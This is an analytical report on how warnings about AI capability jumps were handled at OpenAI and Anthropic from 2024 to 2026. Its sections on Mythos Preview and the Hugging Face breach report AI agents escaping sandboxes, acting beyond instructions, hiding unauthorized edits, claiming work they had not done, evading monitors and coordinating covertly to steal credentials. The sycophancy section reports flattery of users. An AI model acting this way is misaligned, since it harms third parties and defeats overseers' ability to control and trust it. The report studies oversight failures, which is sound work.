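Lindsey Held, a spokesperson for OpenAI, acknowledged that the launch had been stressful but denied that the company had "cut corners" on safety. She said OpenAI had done extensive internal and external testing, had held back some multimedia features for further safety work, and would allow more time in future.

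The testers foresaw that they would be short of time, and they told both the people who could change that and the group that would review the results. The launch date did not change. "Known and overruled" therefore fits this episode best, although leaders overruled a request for more time, not a warning of danger. Most of the employees who complained expected GPT-4o to pass, and by OpenAI's own measure it did. The system card that OpenAI published in August rated the model no higher than "medium" risk, a level at which the company's framework allowed release.

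Critics gave the fallback plan too little credit. Having a tested substitute ready made it much easier to act on a bad test result, because OpenAI would not have to cancel the launch. But the plan only protected against dangers that testers could find within the week. Outside red teamers had spent months with earlier snapshots, which reduced this problem but didn't remove it, because the final version could differ from those snapshots.

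The party is weaker evidence than it sounds, because companies plan events before they know that a product is ready. But it does suggest that leaders already expected GPT-4o to pass and had begun to plan around that. To change those plans, the testers' results would have had to be bad enough to reverse that expectation within days.

### Days where there had been months

In April 2025, less than a year after Held promised more time, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test new models. It cited eight unnamed people familiar with the process. Some testers had less than a week with o3, compared with about six months for GPT-4. One person who had tested GPT-4 said some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

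OpenAI replied that automation and other improvements had made its tests faster. Its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

This reply is partly convincing, because by the Frontier Model Forum's figures a short schedule need not be a careless one. But automation helps much less with abilities that nobody thought to test for, because people have to explore the model to find them. It was also a poor time to assume that gains would be small, since o3's virology skills came years earlier than most experts expected. There is no evidence, though, that OpenAI missed those skills because of its schedule.

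If the anonymous accounts are accurate, OpenAI's leaders knew that testers had much less time than before and accepted it. They may have come to see short tests as normal, much as NASA did with damaged O-rings.

Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who joined OpenAI's board in August 2024, gave the company's strongest sworn defense. "It has not been my experience that OpenAI has prioritized profit over safety," he testified, adding that about 200 people there worked on safety. Kolter could judge the 2025 tests from his time on the board, but not the tests of GPT-4o or earlier models. As a director, he also shares responsibility for the conduct he defended.

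A headcount also does little to show who is considering future models. Campbell testified that OpenAI told her at the end of 2024 that it would dissolve her team, AGI Readiness, which considered the risks of artificial general intelligence and how to reduce them. The Superalignment team, which worked on keeping much more capable systems under human control, had also ended that year. Unlike most people who test models before release, both teams had reason to consider models that did not exist yet.

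### The sycophantic update

The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that OpenAI finished releasing on April 25, 2025. The new version flattered users, encouraged their anger and supported impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later, and in May it published an account of the mistake, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

Before the launch, OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good. In an A/B test, which compares two versions on real users, the small group that tried the new model seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers who had talked to the model at length felt its behavior was slightly off. They were uneasy about its tone and style but did not identify the problem as sycophancy. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although its researchers had been discussing the risk for some time.

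OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the numbers and released the update. It later called this "the wrong call."

The people making the decision knew of the testers' early sign and went ahead. But they had little understanding of the danger, because the testers could offer only an impression and the measurements pointed the other way. The user test was also misleading, though this is easier to see in hindsight. People tend to like flattery, so a sycophantic model should do well in a test of which version users prefer. OpenAI thought it had made the problem worse in training by rewarding the model for thumbs-up ratings from users.

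OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle and did not announce it in advance. As with Turbo, the company believed the change was minor before it had the evidence, and that belief affected how much scrutiny the model got.

It also mattered that OpenAI had no formal rule for stopping a launch over a bad personality alone. Its safety reviews concentrated on severe harms such as help with weapons. The company promised to treat behavior problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence was an impression and the measurements looked good. It also planned to add tests for sycophancy and to give more weight to testers who simply talk to a model. These changes would have helped the testers in April, but they would not help a researcher with doubts about a model still in planning, because nobody can talk to it yet.

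## When has an expected jump changed a decision before release?

In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each predicted that a coming model might give dangerous help with biological weapons, and each had stronger safeguards ready when it released the model. These are the best public examples of a capability forecast reaching the people who needed it. In 2026, Anthropic also acted on early signs that Claude Mythos Preview would be unusually capable, though the risk report it published the day staff began using the model did not cover it.

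### Biology safeguards in 2025

After testing Claude 3.7 Sonnet on weapons-related subjects, Anthropic wrote in the model's system card on February 24, 2025, that there was a substantial probability its next model would need AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards. No earlier model had needed these stronger protections, which Anthropic's framework required for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons.

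Anthropic had already begun work on the most important safeguard, a set of classifiers. These are separate models that check conversations as they happen and block dangerous ones. Earlier that month, Anthropic had invited the public to try to get past a prototype. It was also improving its security against theft. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), its controls now include a limit on how fast data can leave sensitive systems. A second employee must also approve access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

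On May 22, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, although it had not established that the model needed them. In one trial, participants planning how to acquire a biological weapon scored about two and a half times as high with help from Opus 4 as with the internet alone. Anthropic did not treat this as proof that the model had crossed the threshold, but thought the result was too close to the threshold to dismiss. Under its framework, anyone who wanted to keep the weaker safeguards had to show that they were sufficient, so this uncertainty was enough to justify the stronger ones.

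Preparation probably made that doubt easier to admit. Under the old framework, declaring that a model had crossed a higher threshold could mean very demanding safeguards or even a pause, which gave the company a reason not to declare it. According to GovAI, Anthropic later cited this problem when it rewrote the policy. With Opus 4, it had already done much of the work on safeguards. Without three months of preparation, leaders might have had to choose after the same trial between delaying the launch and arguing that the danger was not quite proven.

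The preparation was also less complete than it looked. Eight days before the launch, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as employees with persistent access to the systems that process model weights. The forecast had helped get the filters built in time, but Anthropic had not made sure they were on wherever people used its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported in August 2026 that the chats took place over eleven months, and that Anthropic had downgraded the safety verdict it gave itself in February.

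OpenAI added a safeguard against biological risk before its models reached the capability level it expected. In February 2025, in the system card for deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, it wrote that its models were on the cusp of helping novices create known biological threats. It expected them to cross its High threshold in the near future. In April it added a monitor for biological risk to o3 and o4-mini, although it had rated neither model High.

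On June 18, OpenAI said publicly that it expected upcoming models to reach the High level in biology. It said it was preparing by training models to refuse harmful requests and handle ambiguous ones cautiously, building systems to detect misuse, working with biologists to test its defenses, and strengthening its security. It also planned a July meeting on biodefense with government researchers and nonprofit groups.

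ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could operate a computer, was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in biology. OpenAI released it on July 17 with the new safeguards. As Anthropic had with Opus 4, OpenAI called the classification a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. The June notice came only 29 days before the release. If OpenAI had started work on the safeguards in June, it would probably not have finished in time.

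Both predictions covered only the near future, and they were much more accurate than those of the outside experts who expected no model to match a top team of virologists until after 2030. They could also easily reach the people making decisions, because evaluators had just tested the skill in question, the framework had a threshold for it, and other staff were already building the safeguard. A training engineer who expects a jump but doesn't know what kind has none of these advantages.

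Neither prediction is known to have delayed a launch. The companies could heed the warnings and still release their products, so these cases do not show what leaders would have done if the safeguards had not been ready. The evidence also comes mainly from the companies, which have more reason to publicize warnings they acted on than ones they ignored.

A later forecast at Anthropic changed only what the company wrote down. In a post that NDTV quoted in February 2026, Anthropic said it had promised its sabotage reports because it "knew future models would be close" to its threshold for automated AI research. Promising the reports was a useful response to the forecast, but a report protects people only if someone changes a plan after reading it.

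### A day's delay for Mythos Preview

Anthropic had a less specific warning with Mythos Preview. Early signs in training suggested the model would have very strong general capabilities. Staff worried it might damage Anthropic's own systems, so for the first time they delayed a model's wide internal use until it had gone through a 24-hour alignment review. The review checked whether the model would act against Anthropic's interests.

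Until then, Anthropic had let staff use a new version as soon as the tests run during training looked acceptable. That included coding tools in which a model can take many actions without asking for approval. Anthropic described how, for Mythos Preview, it kept the first usable version out of such tools and gave it only to a small testing group. Specialists in alignment, security and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) ran about a dozen checks at once. For example:

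- They gave the model a week of real coding requests from Anthropic's staff and monitored what it did.
- They tested whether it deliberately did badly on tests for dangerous capabilities.
- They suppressed its internal signs of recognizing a test, to see whether it then behaved differently.
- Security specialists tried to get it to steal its own weights or the company's most important cryptographic keys.

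The model refused to help with the thefts, even under pressure, and the team found no sign that it was consistently pursuing harmful goals of its own. But it was better than its predecessor at completing hidden side tasks without a monitor noticing, and it sometimes claimed to have done work it had not done. The team combined its findings into a recommendation to go ahead, which research leaders reviewed. Anthropic made the model available to staff on February 24, 2026.

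This is good evidence that an early sign can change a decision about internal deployment. People who saw the model in training, or saw its results, passed their concern to colleagues who could test it and leaders who could keep it out of use. No published rule required them to do this. Anthropic waited only a day, though, so the case is weak evidence of how long it would have waited given the same signs.

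### What the review missed

The most worrying behavior appeared only after the review. Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant incidents during internal deployment, nearly all involving early versions of the model. In one test, a simulated user told the model to escape from a sandbox, a computer with restricted access to other systems, and message the researcher in charge. The model did both, then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked. Another time, when a researcher asked it to stop one evaluation, it stopped similar evaluations belonging to every user, despite specific warnings to be careful.

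In rarer cases, early versions tried to conceal what they had done. One found a way to edit files without permission and then kept the edits out of the change history. Anthropic put the rate of such concealment below 0.001% of interactions. If the rate had been exactly 0.001%, reviewers would have needed about 300,000 interactions for a 95% chance of seeing even one case:

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^300,000 ≈ 0.95

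A small group working for a day would struggle to produce that many realistic sessions. Anthropic added that its automated tester did not easily imitate very long sessions, where the worst behavior tended to occur. The deadline also encouraged reviewers to look for blatant failures. Restricting access made the test safer but less varied than normal use. A longer review with the same tests would therefore have helped only a little.

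Anthropic admitted that it had not known the level of risk when it first let staff use these versions. Monitoring during training had found loosely similar behavior, with the model cheating to complete tasks. This raised some concern, but staff could not tell whether it would carry over to real work. Across training, the model tried to get around network restrictions in about 0.05% of episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%. It used the same technique as in the sandbox escape.

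So the warning that the model would be very strong reached the right people, but they still did not know what to look for. Anthropic said it would repeat the review for future models, rehearse it on earlier versions and run more tests inside the tools that staff use. These changes are sensible because they would use the lead time to prepare better tests, but they would still leave rare failures for staff to discover.

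### The risk report published the same day

Anthropic published its first Risk Report under version 3.0 of its scaling policy on the day it gave staff access to Mythos Preview. In the report, it said it had considered all its models, "including those we run only internally." In an appendix, it described Claude Opus 4.6 as its best model and said none of its internal models had capabilities beyond it.

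The appendix may have been accurate when Anthropic wrote it. It covered models that the company was serving to users or staff, and Mythos Preview became widely available to staff only that day. Anthropic has not said whether it published the report before or after that wider release. The policy also allowed Anthropic to omit an internal model unless it determined that the model could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models, and the 24-hour review had just recommended going ahead. A separate rule covered models that staff began to use between reports.

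Under this reading, Anthropic followed its policy. But its conclusions were out of date almost as soon as it published them. Anthropic's February report had listed conditions under which its argument about sabotage would probably no longer apply to a new model. One was a significant improvement in reasoning, equal to at least three months of progress at the early-2025 pace. Another was a gain from pretraining equivalent to five times as much computing power.

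Mythos Preview probably met at least one of these conditions. Anthropic conceded in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which accompanied the April announcement, that the step from Opus 4.6 was larger than those between previous releases. It therefore gave less weight to its argument that a new model would probably behave like earlier ones. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also treated the February conclusion about automated research as covering only Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so that conclusion did not apply to Mythos Preview.

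It is unclear whether this was a failure to pass on information. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve Risk Reports, while research leaders reviewed the recommendation to let staff use Mythos Preview. The officer also approves relevant deployment decisions, and so may well have known about both. If the report's drafters did not know about the model, somebody should have told them. If they knew, Anthropic chose a narrow scope, and better communication would not have helped. Either way, a rule requiring the report to mention any stronger model the company expected to use within a month would have solved the problem.

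### Did Anthropic miss its own deadline?

Critics also asked whether Anthropic should have published its assessment of Mythos Preview sooner. A forum post, *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, examined the two rules that might have applied.

One rule gave Anthropic 30 days to publish a discussion of an internal model after determining that the model posed significant additional risks. Anthropic published on April 7, 42 days after staff got the model. That was late if it made the determination in February, but on time if it did so after about March 8. If it never made the determination, the deadline didn't apply. According to the post, it is uncertain whether Anthropic broke this rule.

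The post made a stronger case under the other rule, which required a discussion whenever Anthropic publicly deployed a significantly more capable model. Anthropic cited this rule to explain its assessment in the April system card, which suggests that it regarded the limited release as a public deployment. But some partners had already been using the model for several weeks. The post reports finding no principled reason to count the April access as public but not the earlier access.

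One reader replied that "public deployment" most naturally means that members of the public can use a model, and they could not use this one. The wording in the system card might have been left over from an earlier draft or a plan for a general release. This defense is reasonable, but the policy would then have had no clear rule for a model available only to selected outside organizations, even when those organizations run much of the world's software. Another reader objected that Anthropic should not benefit from making ambiguous commitments.

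Anthropic does not appear to have answered these criticisms directly. In its April update, it rated the risk from misalignment as very low, but higher than for previous models. It never said whether the difference was "significant" as its policy uses the word. Its admission that it had not known the level of risk at first makes it more plausible that it had made no such judgment in February. But if so, staff were using the model widely before anyone had made the judgment that would have started the 30 days.

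The evidence shows that Anthropic could learn something important about a model and use that knowledge to protect itself, with no firm deadline for telling anyone else. It does not establish that the company broke the internal-use rule. On April 2, Anthropic changed the rule's basis for comparison from its public models to models covered in an earlier Risk Report.

### The restricted release in April

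Tests showed that Mythos Preview could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Attackers could have used the same skill, so Anthropic decided not to offer the model to everyone. It gave access to launch partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. These organizations could use it only for cybersecurity, to fix flaws before attackers found them.

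Anthropic stated in a footnote to the system card that its scaling policy did not require the decision to keep Mythos Preview off general sale. The policy had thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage and automated research, but none specifically for hacking. Anthropic judged that catastrophic risk remained low in every category the policy covered. It thought the risk from novel biological weapons would remain low even after a general release, though with substantial uncertainty.

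The restricted release was therefore a choice by Anthropic's leaders, and a much bigger sacrifice than a day's delay. It is the strongest case here of a developer limiting a product because of a capability jump, but it was not a response to a forecast. Staff had already been using the model for six weeks, and testers had demonstrated the dangerous skill. Early signs in training had suggested only that the model would be strong in general, and no public evidence shows that anyone had planned a restricted release because of them.

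Anthropic disclosed that, late in its evaluation of Mythos Preview, it had found oversights that put it at risk of underestimating the model's capabilities and relying too heavily on monitoring its written reasoning. In the alignment update, the company also reported errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It did not think these errors posed significant safety risks with Mythos Preview, but said the same standard of rigor would be insufficient for more capable models.

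A forecast can help catch such mistakes. If the training team expects a very strong model and the tests suggest a modest one, evaluators have a reason to check the tests before they trust the result. Anthropic had adopted a version of this idea in February, when it assumed in its argument about sabotage that a model's measured abilities were not dramatically lower than its size, training method and earlier performance would suggest. An unexplained decline late in training would probably have led to an investigation into whether the model was underperforming on purpose. There is no evidence that such a comparison exposed the oversights with Mythos Preview.

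The check would be particularly useful now that many tests have become too easy. Mythos Preview scored near the maximum on many of Anthropic's most objective evaluations, so the company relied more on capability trends, which it called noisy, and on staff reports, which it called subjective. It concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold for automated research, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

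### Internal models in the August report

Anthropic's next Risk Report, published on August 14, 2026, discussed models the public could not use. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that one of them, Model 2, appeared more powerful than Mythos. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low," citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

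The report contained enough detail for outsiders to judge roughly how much stronger Model 2 was. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic considered it somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, though the gap was smaller than the one between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. It was only 1.5 points ahead on the company's general index, or a little over a month of progress at the old pace. But it scored 62.8% on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz suspected that the index understated Model 2's strength because Anthropic had built the model mainly for internal work. Another internal model, Model 1, was broadly similar to the Mythos models.

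This fixes the most obvious problem with the February report. Outsiders learned that Anthropic had a stronger model than any it sold, and could see how that affected its risk assessment. They could not have learned this from a system card published only when a model was released.

The timing problem remains, because the August report covered events only up to July 15, 30 days before publication. If staff had begun using another model on July 16 that was as far ahead of its predecessors as Mythos Preview was, Anthropic could have left it out. The separate deadline for internal models would have helped only once the company had determined that the model was in scope. Some delay is unavoidable, since a 186-page document takes time to write and check, but a short note on any major change since the cutoff would take very little time.

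The report also assessed the risk from existing models. It considered how they might corrupt later models, but did not estimate how dangerous those later models would be. Mowshowitz wanted Anthropic to add such projections and to say where its safeguards were on track to be ready, though he accepted that the document was already very long. A section of projections would have been the place for a forecast like the one from February 2025. Without it, a training team that expected a jump in the autumn had no obvious place in the report to record it.

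Covering internal models also helps only if the company notices what they do. Mowshowitz pointed out that models in an Anthropic evaluation had unintended internet access and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic discovered this only through a later review prompted by events at OpenAI. Outside reviewers might catch some such mistakes, but when Anthropic published its August report, the Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to request an external review of it.

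### Lead time, ownership and discretion

| Decision | What staff had to go on | Notice | Did a published rule require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-3 safeguards for Opus 4, May 2025 | A prediction based on tests of the previous model | 87 days | Yes, because Anthropic could not rule out the threshold |
| High-level biology safeguards for ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | A prediction based on tests of earlier models | 142 days | Yes, once OpenAI treated the model as High |
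| 24-hour review of Mythos Preview, February 2026 | Early signs in training | Not public | No |
| Restricted release of Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Test results and internal use | At most 42 days from first wide internal use | No |

Lead time mattered most in the biology cases, because nobody can build and test a new system of filters in the last week before a launch. Both companies had begun well before they published their predictions. But lead time was useful only because staff knew what to build. They had expected progress in a particular skill, whereas the early signs from Mythos Preview suggested a model that was stronger in general. Seeing such general signs earlier would have given staff time for better tests, but not necessarily for the right safeguard.

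Making specific people or groups responsible for the decision probably helped as well. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer had to decide whether Opus 4 could keep the weaker protections. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group had to judge whether the safeguards for a High model were sufficient. Staff who prepared early therefore knew that someone would ask to see the results. The effect of these roles is hard to separate from that of the thresholds, since an officer with no threshold to apply would have had much less reason to ask.

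Anthropic had no threshold for Mythos Preview's most worrying skill and no established procedure for reviewing the model before internal use. Its staff and leaders used their own judgment, and in both cases they were more cautious than the policy required. Their discretion was valuable because the policy was written without this situation in mind. Discretion would have been much less valuable at a company whose leaders were determined to launch, or at Anthropic in a year when a competitor was about to release a similar model.

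Anthropic was confident enough that Mythos Preview would be unusually strong to keep it away from the company's own systems for a day. But no rule required anyone to include that expectation in the Risk Report, so the report was left unchanged. Anthropic's promise to repeat the 24-hour review gives future staff a precedent to cite, but because the promise is a statement in a system card, it is easier to drop than a requirement in the scaling policy, which the company can change only with the board's approval and a public record of the change.

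## What happened to the early signs at OpenAI in the summer of 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An OpenAI team had noticed odd behavior by agents in late May, more than six weeks before the breach, and monitoring tools had raised two alarms before it happened. Unlike forecasts, these early signs were observations of things the agents had already done.

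OpenAI published the fullest account in a technical report on August 26 and summarized it in a blog post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, also studied the agents' behavior, but OpenAI asked them to cover only July 7 to 13 (Forlini, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). The account of what staff knew in May and June is therefore OpenAI's own.

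### Who knew what, and when

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents escaped the isolated test environment by combining previously unknown flaws in its supporting software. They used a shared internal service as a message board to trade discoveries. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the hacking, and GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's new flagship, played a smaller part.

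| Date | What people at OpenAI knew | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and instances of forbidden internet access. | In early July, the leaders handling security incidents were still unaware of the board. |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and the message board. | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. |
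| July 5 | Responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the shared service. | Staff closed the known routes and rebuilt the service. Tests resumed on July 7. |
| July 11–13 | Nobody knew that agents were inside Hugging Face's systems. | The agents took credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories. |
| July 17 | Staff knew that Hugging Face had announced an attack the day before. | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack affected its data. |
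| July 20 | Responders found that their agents held credentials stolen in the attack. | OpenAI told Hugging Face, and announced its role the next day. |

### Where the early signs stopped

The first handoff was from the team that noticed the behavior in May to the people responsible for security incidents. OpenAI has not named the team or said whether it reported what it saw. Agents had started using the board during training runs. OpenAI says reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward in a way the designers did not intend, is a common problem that it constantly works to fix, so the team may have thought it had found another example. The most likely explanation is that the team did not pass on what it saw, but it may also have had little guidance, since OpenAI did not begin defining which kinds of model misbehavior staff must escalate until after the breach.

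On June 27 the alarm worked, and responders correctly identified the cause. OpenAI has not explained why the on-call staff let the test continue. One plausible reason is that the models' task in ExploitGym is to hack, so an alarm about hacking could have looked like evidence that the test was working. In Wohlstetter's terms, the hacking expected in the test was noise. However, the responders had also found that agents were communicating with one another and using the shared service to reach other parts of the network, neither of which was part of the test. People whose advice could have stopped the run had this information, so "no rule for acting on it" fits the decision better than a failure to pass on information.

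The third handoff, between the people who responded on June 27 and the leaders who handled the July 5 incident, is harder to explain. The responders knew about the message board. Eight days later, according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know that the board existed or understand the significance of the agents' communication. So the information was lost within the company's security response, not only between researchers and security staff. This resembles Vaughan's structural secrecy, since it could happen without anyone hiding anything.

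Even without that information, the leaders had good reason to be cautious, because there was evidence that someone or something had taken over a service used across the research environment. Responders had also connected earlier activity there to a hacking test. Staff treated the incident mainly as a set of software flaws. They blocked the routes they knew about, removed exposed credentials and reported a flaw to the software's maker. Rebuilding the service happened to erase the message board, which may have made the problem look solved.

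By July 8, agents were back on the internet and had built a new board. Patching one flaw had not stopped the models, which kept looking for others. Anyone who had connected the observations from May, June and early July would have had reason to ask why the models kept trying, and whether to run them again before finding out. OpenAI has not said whether pressure to ship, which testers had complained about with GPT-4o, influenced the two-day turnaround.

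Plenty of evidence was visible once the tests resumed. METR and Redwood Research counted 70,000 messages on the board from about 1,200 agents, and roughly 700 of those agents joined the attack. OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting, but did not use them on these tests.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably somewhat generous, because OpenAI improved the monitors' ability to recognize this kind of behavior after studying the incident. A day would have been enough to stop the test but not to rebuild the environment, whereas the team's observation in May gave the company about 46 days.

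In its later reviews, OpenAI also found that cheating and unauthorized communication had become more common over a training run that contributed to the research model. If nobody was measuring those rates at the time, there was no early sign to pass on. Evaluators could have learned from the trend what to watch for before they gave the model a hacking test.

The last handoff was between the two companies, when OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17. Neither is known to have realized then that they were dealing with the same agents. Hugging Face's investigation found the name of an OpenAI server, but it is unclear whether anyone had recognized it by then. On July 19, an alert at OpenAI led responders back to ExploitGym, and they began stopping the test about five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's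 security monitoring tool, a detail that Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* highlighted.

OpenAI acted quickly once harm to another company was confirmed, though two months of early signs had not prompted a similar response. After responders made the connection on July 20, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym that day. It stopped all training and use of the research model by July 25, although on July 29 staff found another checkpoint from the same family still running. Executives received regular reports.

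### "Could have" or "should have"

OpenAI accepted slightly more blame in its blog post than in the technical report it published the same day. In the report, it wrote that with hindsight some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response." In the post, it wrote that they "should have," and acknowledged weaknesses in how it had escalated warnings. Axios reported that OpenAI had missed and failed to act on several warning signs.

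Hindsight makes the May observation look clearer than it was. OpenAI has not published how many similar alerts its staff handled that spring, so outsiders can't tell how much this one stood out. The company also described the incident as an outlier that depended on a rare combination of very hard tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. These points are a reasonable defense of the team in May and a weaker one of the on-call decision in June. They do little to justify restarting the tests on July 7, because by then responders had direct evidence of a serious compromise.

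More of the internal record may become public. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, and other state attorneys general asked it to preserve documents.

### What OpenAI had told people to expect

Seven months before the breach, OpenAI expected its models to keep getting better at hacking. *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (December 2025) reported that their success rate on capture-the-flag challenges, hacking exercises with a hidden answer, had risen from 27% in August to 76% in November. The company was planning "as though each new model could reach 'High'" in cybersecurity, the level at which a model removes existing obstacles to large-scale cyberattacks.

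The forecast was accurate. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex 57 days later, on February 5, 2026. It was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). The company had used the time to work on systems for detecting misuse and a program to give trusted defenders more access. As with biology in 2025, evaluators had measured a specific skill, and the framework had a threshold for it.

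But the forecast covered only the High level. The next level, Critical, applies to a model that meets either of two conditions:

- It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help.
- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

In the December post, OpenAI did not estimate when a model might do either. The capture-the-flag score could not have helped much for long, because a model that already scores 76% can gain at most 24 more points.

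On June 26, the day before the on-call decision, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol did not cross the Critical threshold. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol had found flaws and some components of an attack, but had not produced a complete working attack on its own. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) also called the model's broader abilities a "step change" and cautioned that tests could not capture every way people might use it, but again gave no date for reaching Critical.

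The full release followed on July 9. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI again rated Sol High and reported that in testing the model could not carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks on well-defended targets. Two days after the release, agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers.

The breach does not show that this rating was wrong. The research model carried out most of the breach, while Sol agents reproduced one exploit and copied some private test data. The agents also pooled their discoveries and computing power, which OpenAI said made them far more capable than any one of them alone. A test that measures agents separately can therefore underestimate what they could do together. The evaluators would have needed to foresee this collaboration as well as each model's skill.

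### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The release of GPT-5.3-Codex in February had already raised the question of which safeguards a High model needed inside the company. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework. The accusation mattered legally because California's SB 53, in force since January, requires large AI developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish.

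The Preparedness Framework requires safeguards against misalignment before a model rated High in cybersecurity is deployed internally at large scale. These should prevent harm from a model that acts deceptively or sabotages safety work. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had pointed out in 2025 that cybersecurity is the only category in which the framework requires them. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI didn't appear to have put the safeguards in place.

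OpenAI replied that the group had misread "ambiguous" wording. It said the extra safeguards applied only to models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, based on indirect tests and the judgment of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. But it admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

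Critics were not persuaded. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode wrote that the text did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project noted that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led public rankings for completing tasks autonomously, and argued that OpenAI should have resolved any ambiguity in the rule before the release. California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation.

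The framework's text favors the critics on the narrow point. OpenAI mentions long-range autonomy when it describes the risk from High models, but doesn't make it a condition of the safeguard listed beside that description. OpenAI has a better argument elsewhere in the document, where it accepts proof that a model cannot act autonomously as one way to show that the risk from misalignment is low. On that reading, the safeguard applied, and OpenAI could have met it by showing that the model couldn't act autonomously, though this would have been difficult to do convincingly without a definitive test.

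OpenAI's interpretation also depended on an implicit forecast, because the exemption was safe only while models lacked long-range autonomy. Somebody needed to estimate when models would acquire it, but the framework didn't assign anyone to do so. Five months later, agents worked for days on the attack on Hugging Face.

### Two readings of July

OpenAI first disclosed its role in the attack on July 21. Four days later, several safety advocates said the company might have passed its own Critical threshold, as Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, thought "a plain reading" of the definition supported that view. Calvin said the research model looked "awfully like" one that met the definition. Returning to the February dispute, Johnston also argued that the model clearly had long-range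 autonomy and asked where the safeguards were now.

OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about whether the models were Critical. In September it called Astra the first model it had designated Critical, which implies that it had not given the July research model that rating.

Johnston acknowledged a weakness in the critics' case. The first condition for Critical requires exploits of all severity levels, and the attack may not have demonstrated the most severe kind. The second condition fits the incident better. OpenAI concluded, in language close to its own definition, that the agents had shown they could "successfully attack hardened production environments." A defender could reply that the definition applies to a single model, while hundreds of agents took part, some using passwords that other people had exposed online. The framework has no guidance on rating a group of agents.

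OpenAI's main defense was that its normal safeguards would have prevented the incident. It had deliberately turned off protections that customers' versions have. It based its conclusion on retrospective testing, which found that the usual ChatGPT setup could reduce attempts to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. That is reassuring about customers' use of the models, but not about how the company handled them internally. OpenAI had a good reason to turn off filters that block hacking, since they would have lowered the scores, but that reason does not apply to monitors that only watch what a model does and alert staff.

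Outsiders also disagreed about how open OpenAI had been. In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) quoted Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, expressing gratitude for the company's collaboration. By July 25, Delangue was asking it for "radical transparency," including details of the hack that others could study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins said the announcement was public relations first and an admission of fault second. METR later praised OpenAI for providing about 1,300 transcripts of agents' activity, including their reasoning.

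### Astra reaches Critical

OpenAI announced on August 7 that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra. It had placed Sol below the Critical threshold only six weeks earlier, and had released its first High model only six months earlier.

In June, Sol had been unable to produce a complete attack on a browser. By September 1, Astra had built one in further tests. The attack escaped the browser's protections and ran commands on the computer, and OpenAI designated Astra Critical. The step from Sol to Astra looks like a capability jump on this skill.

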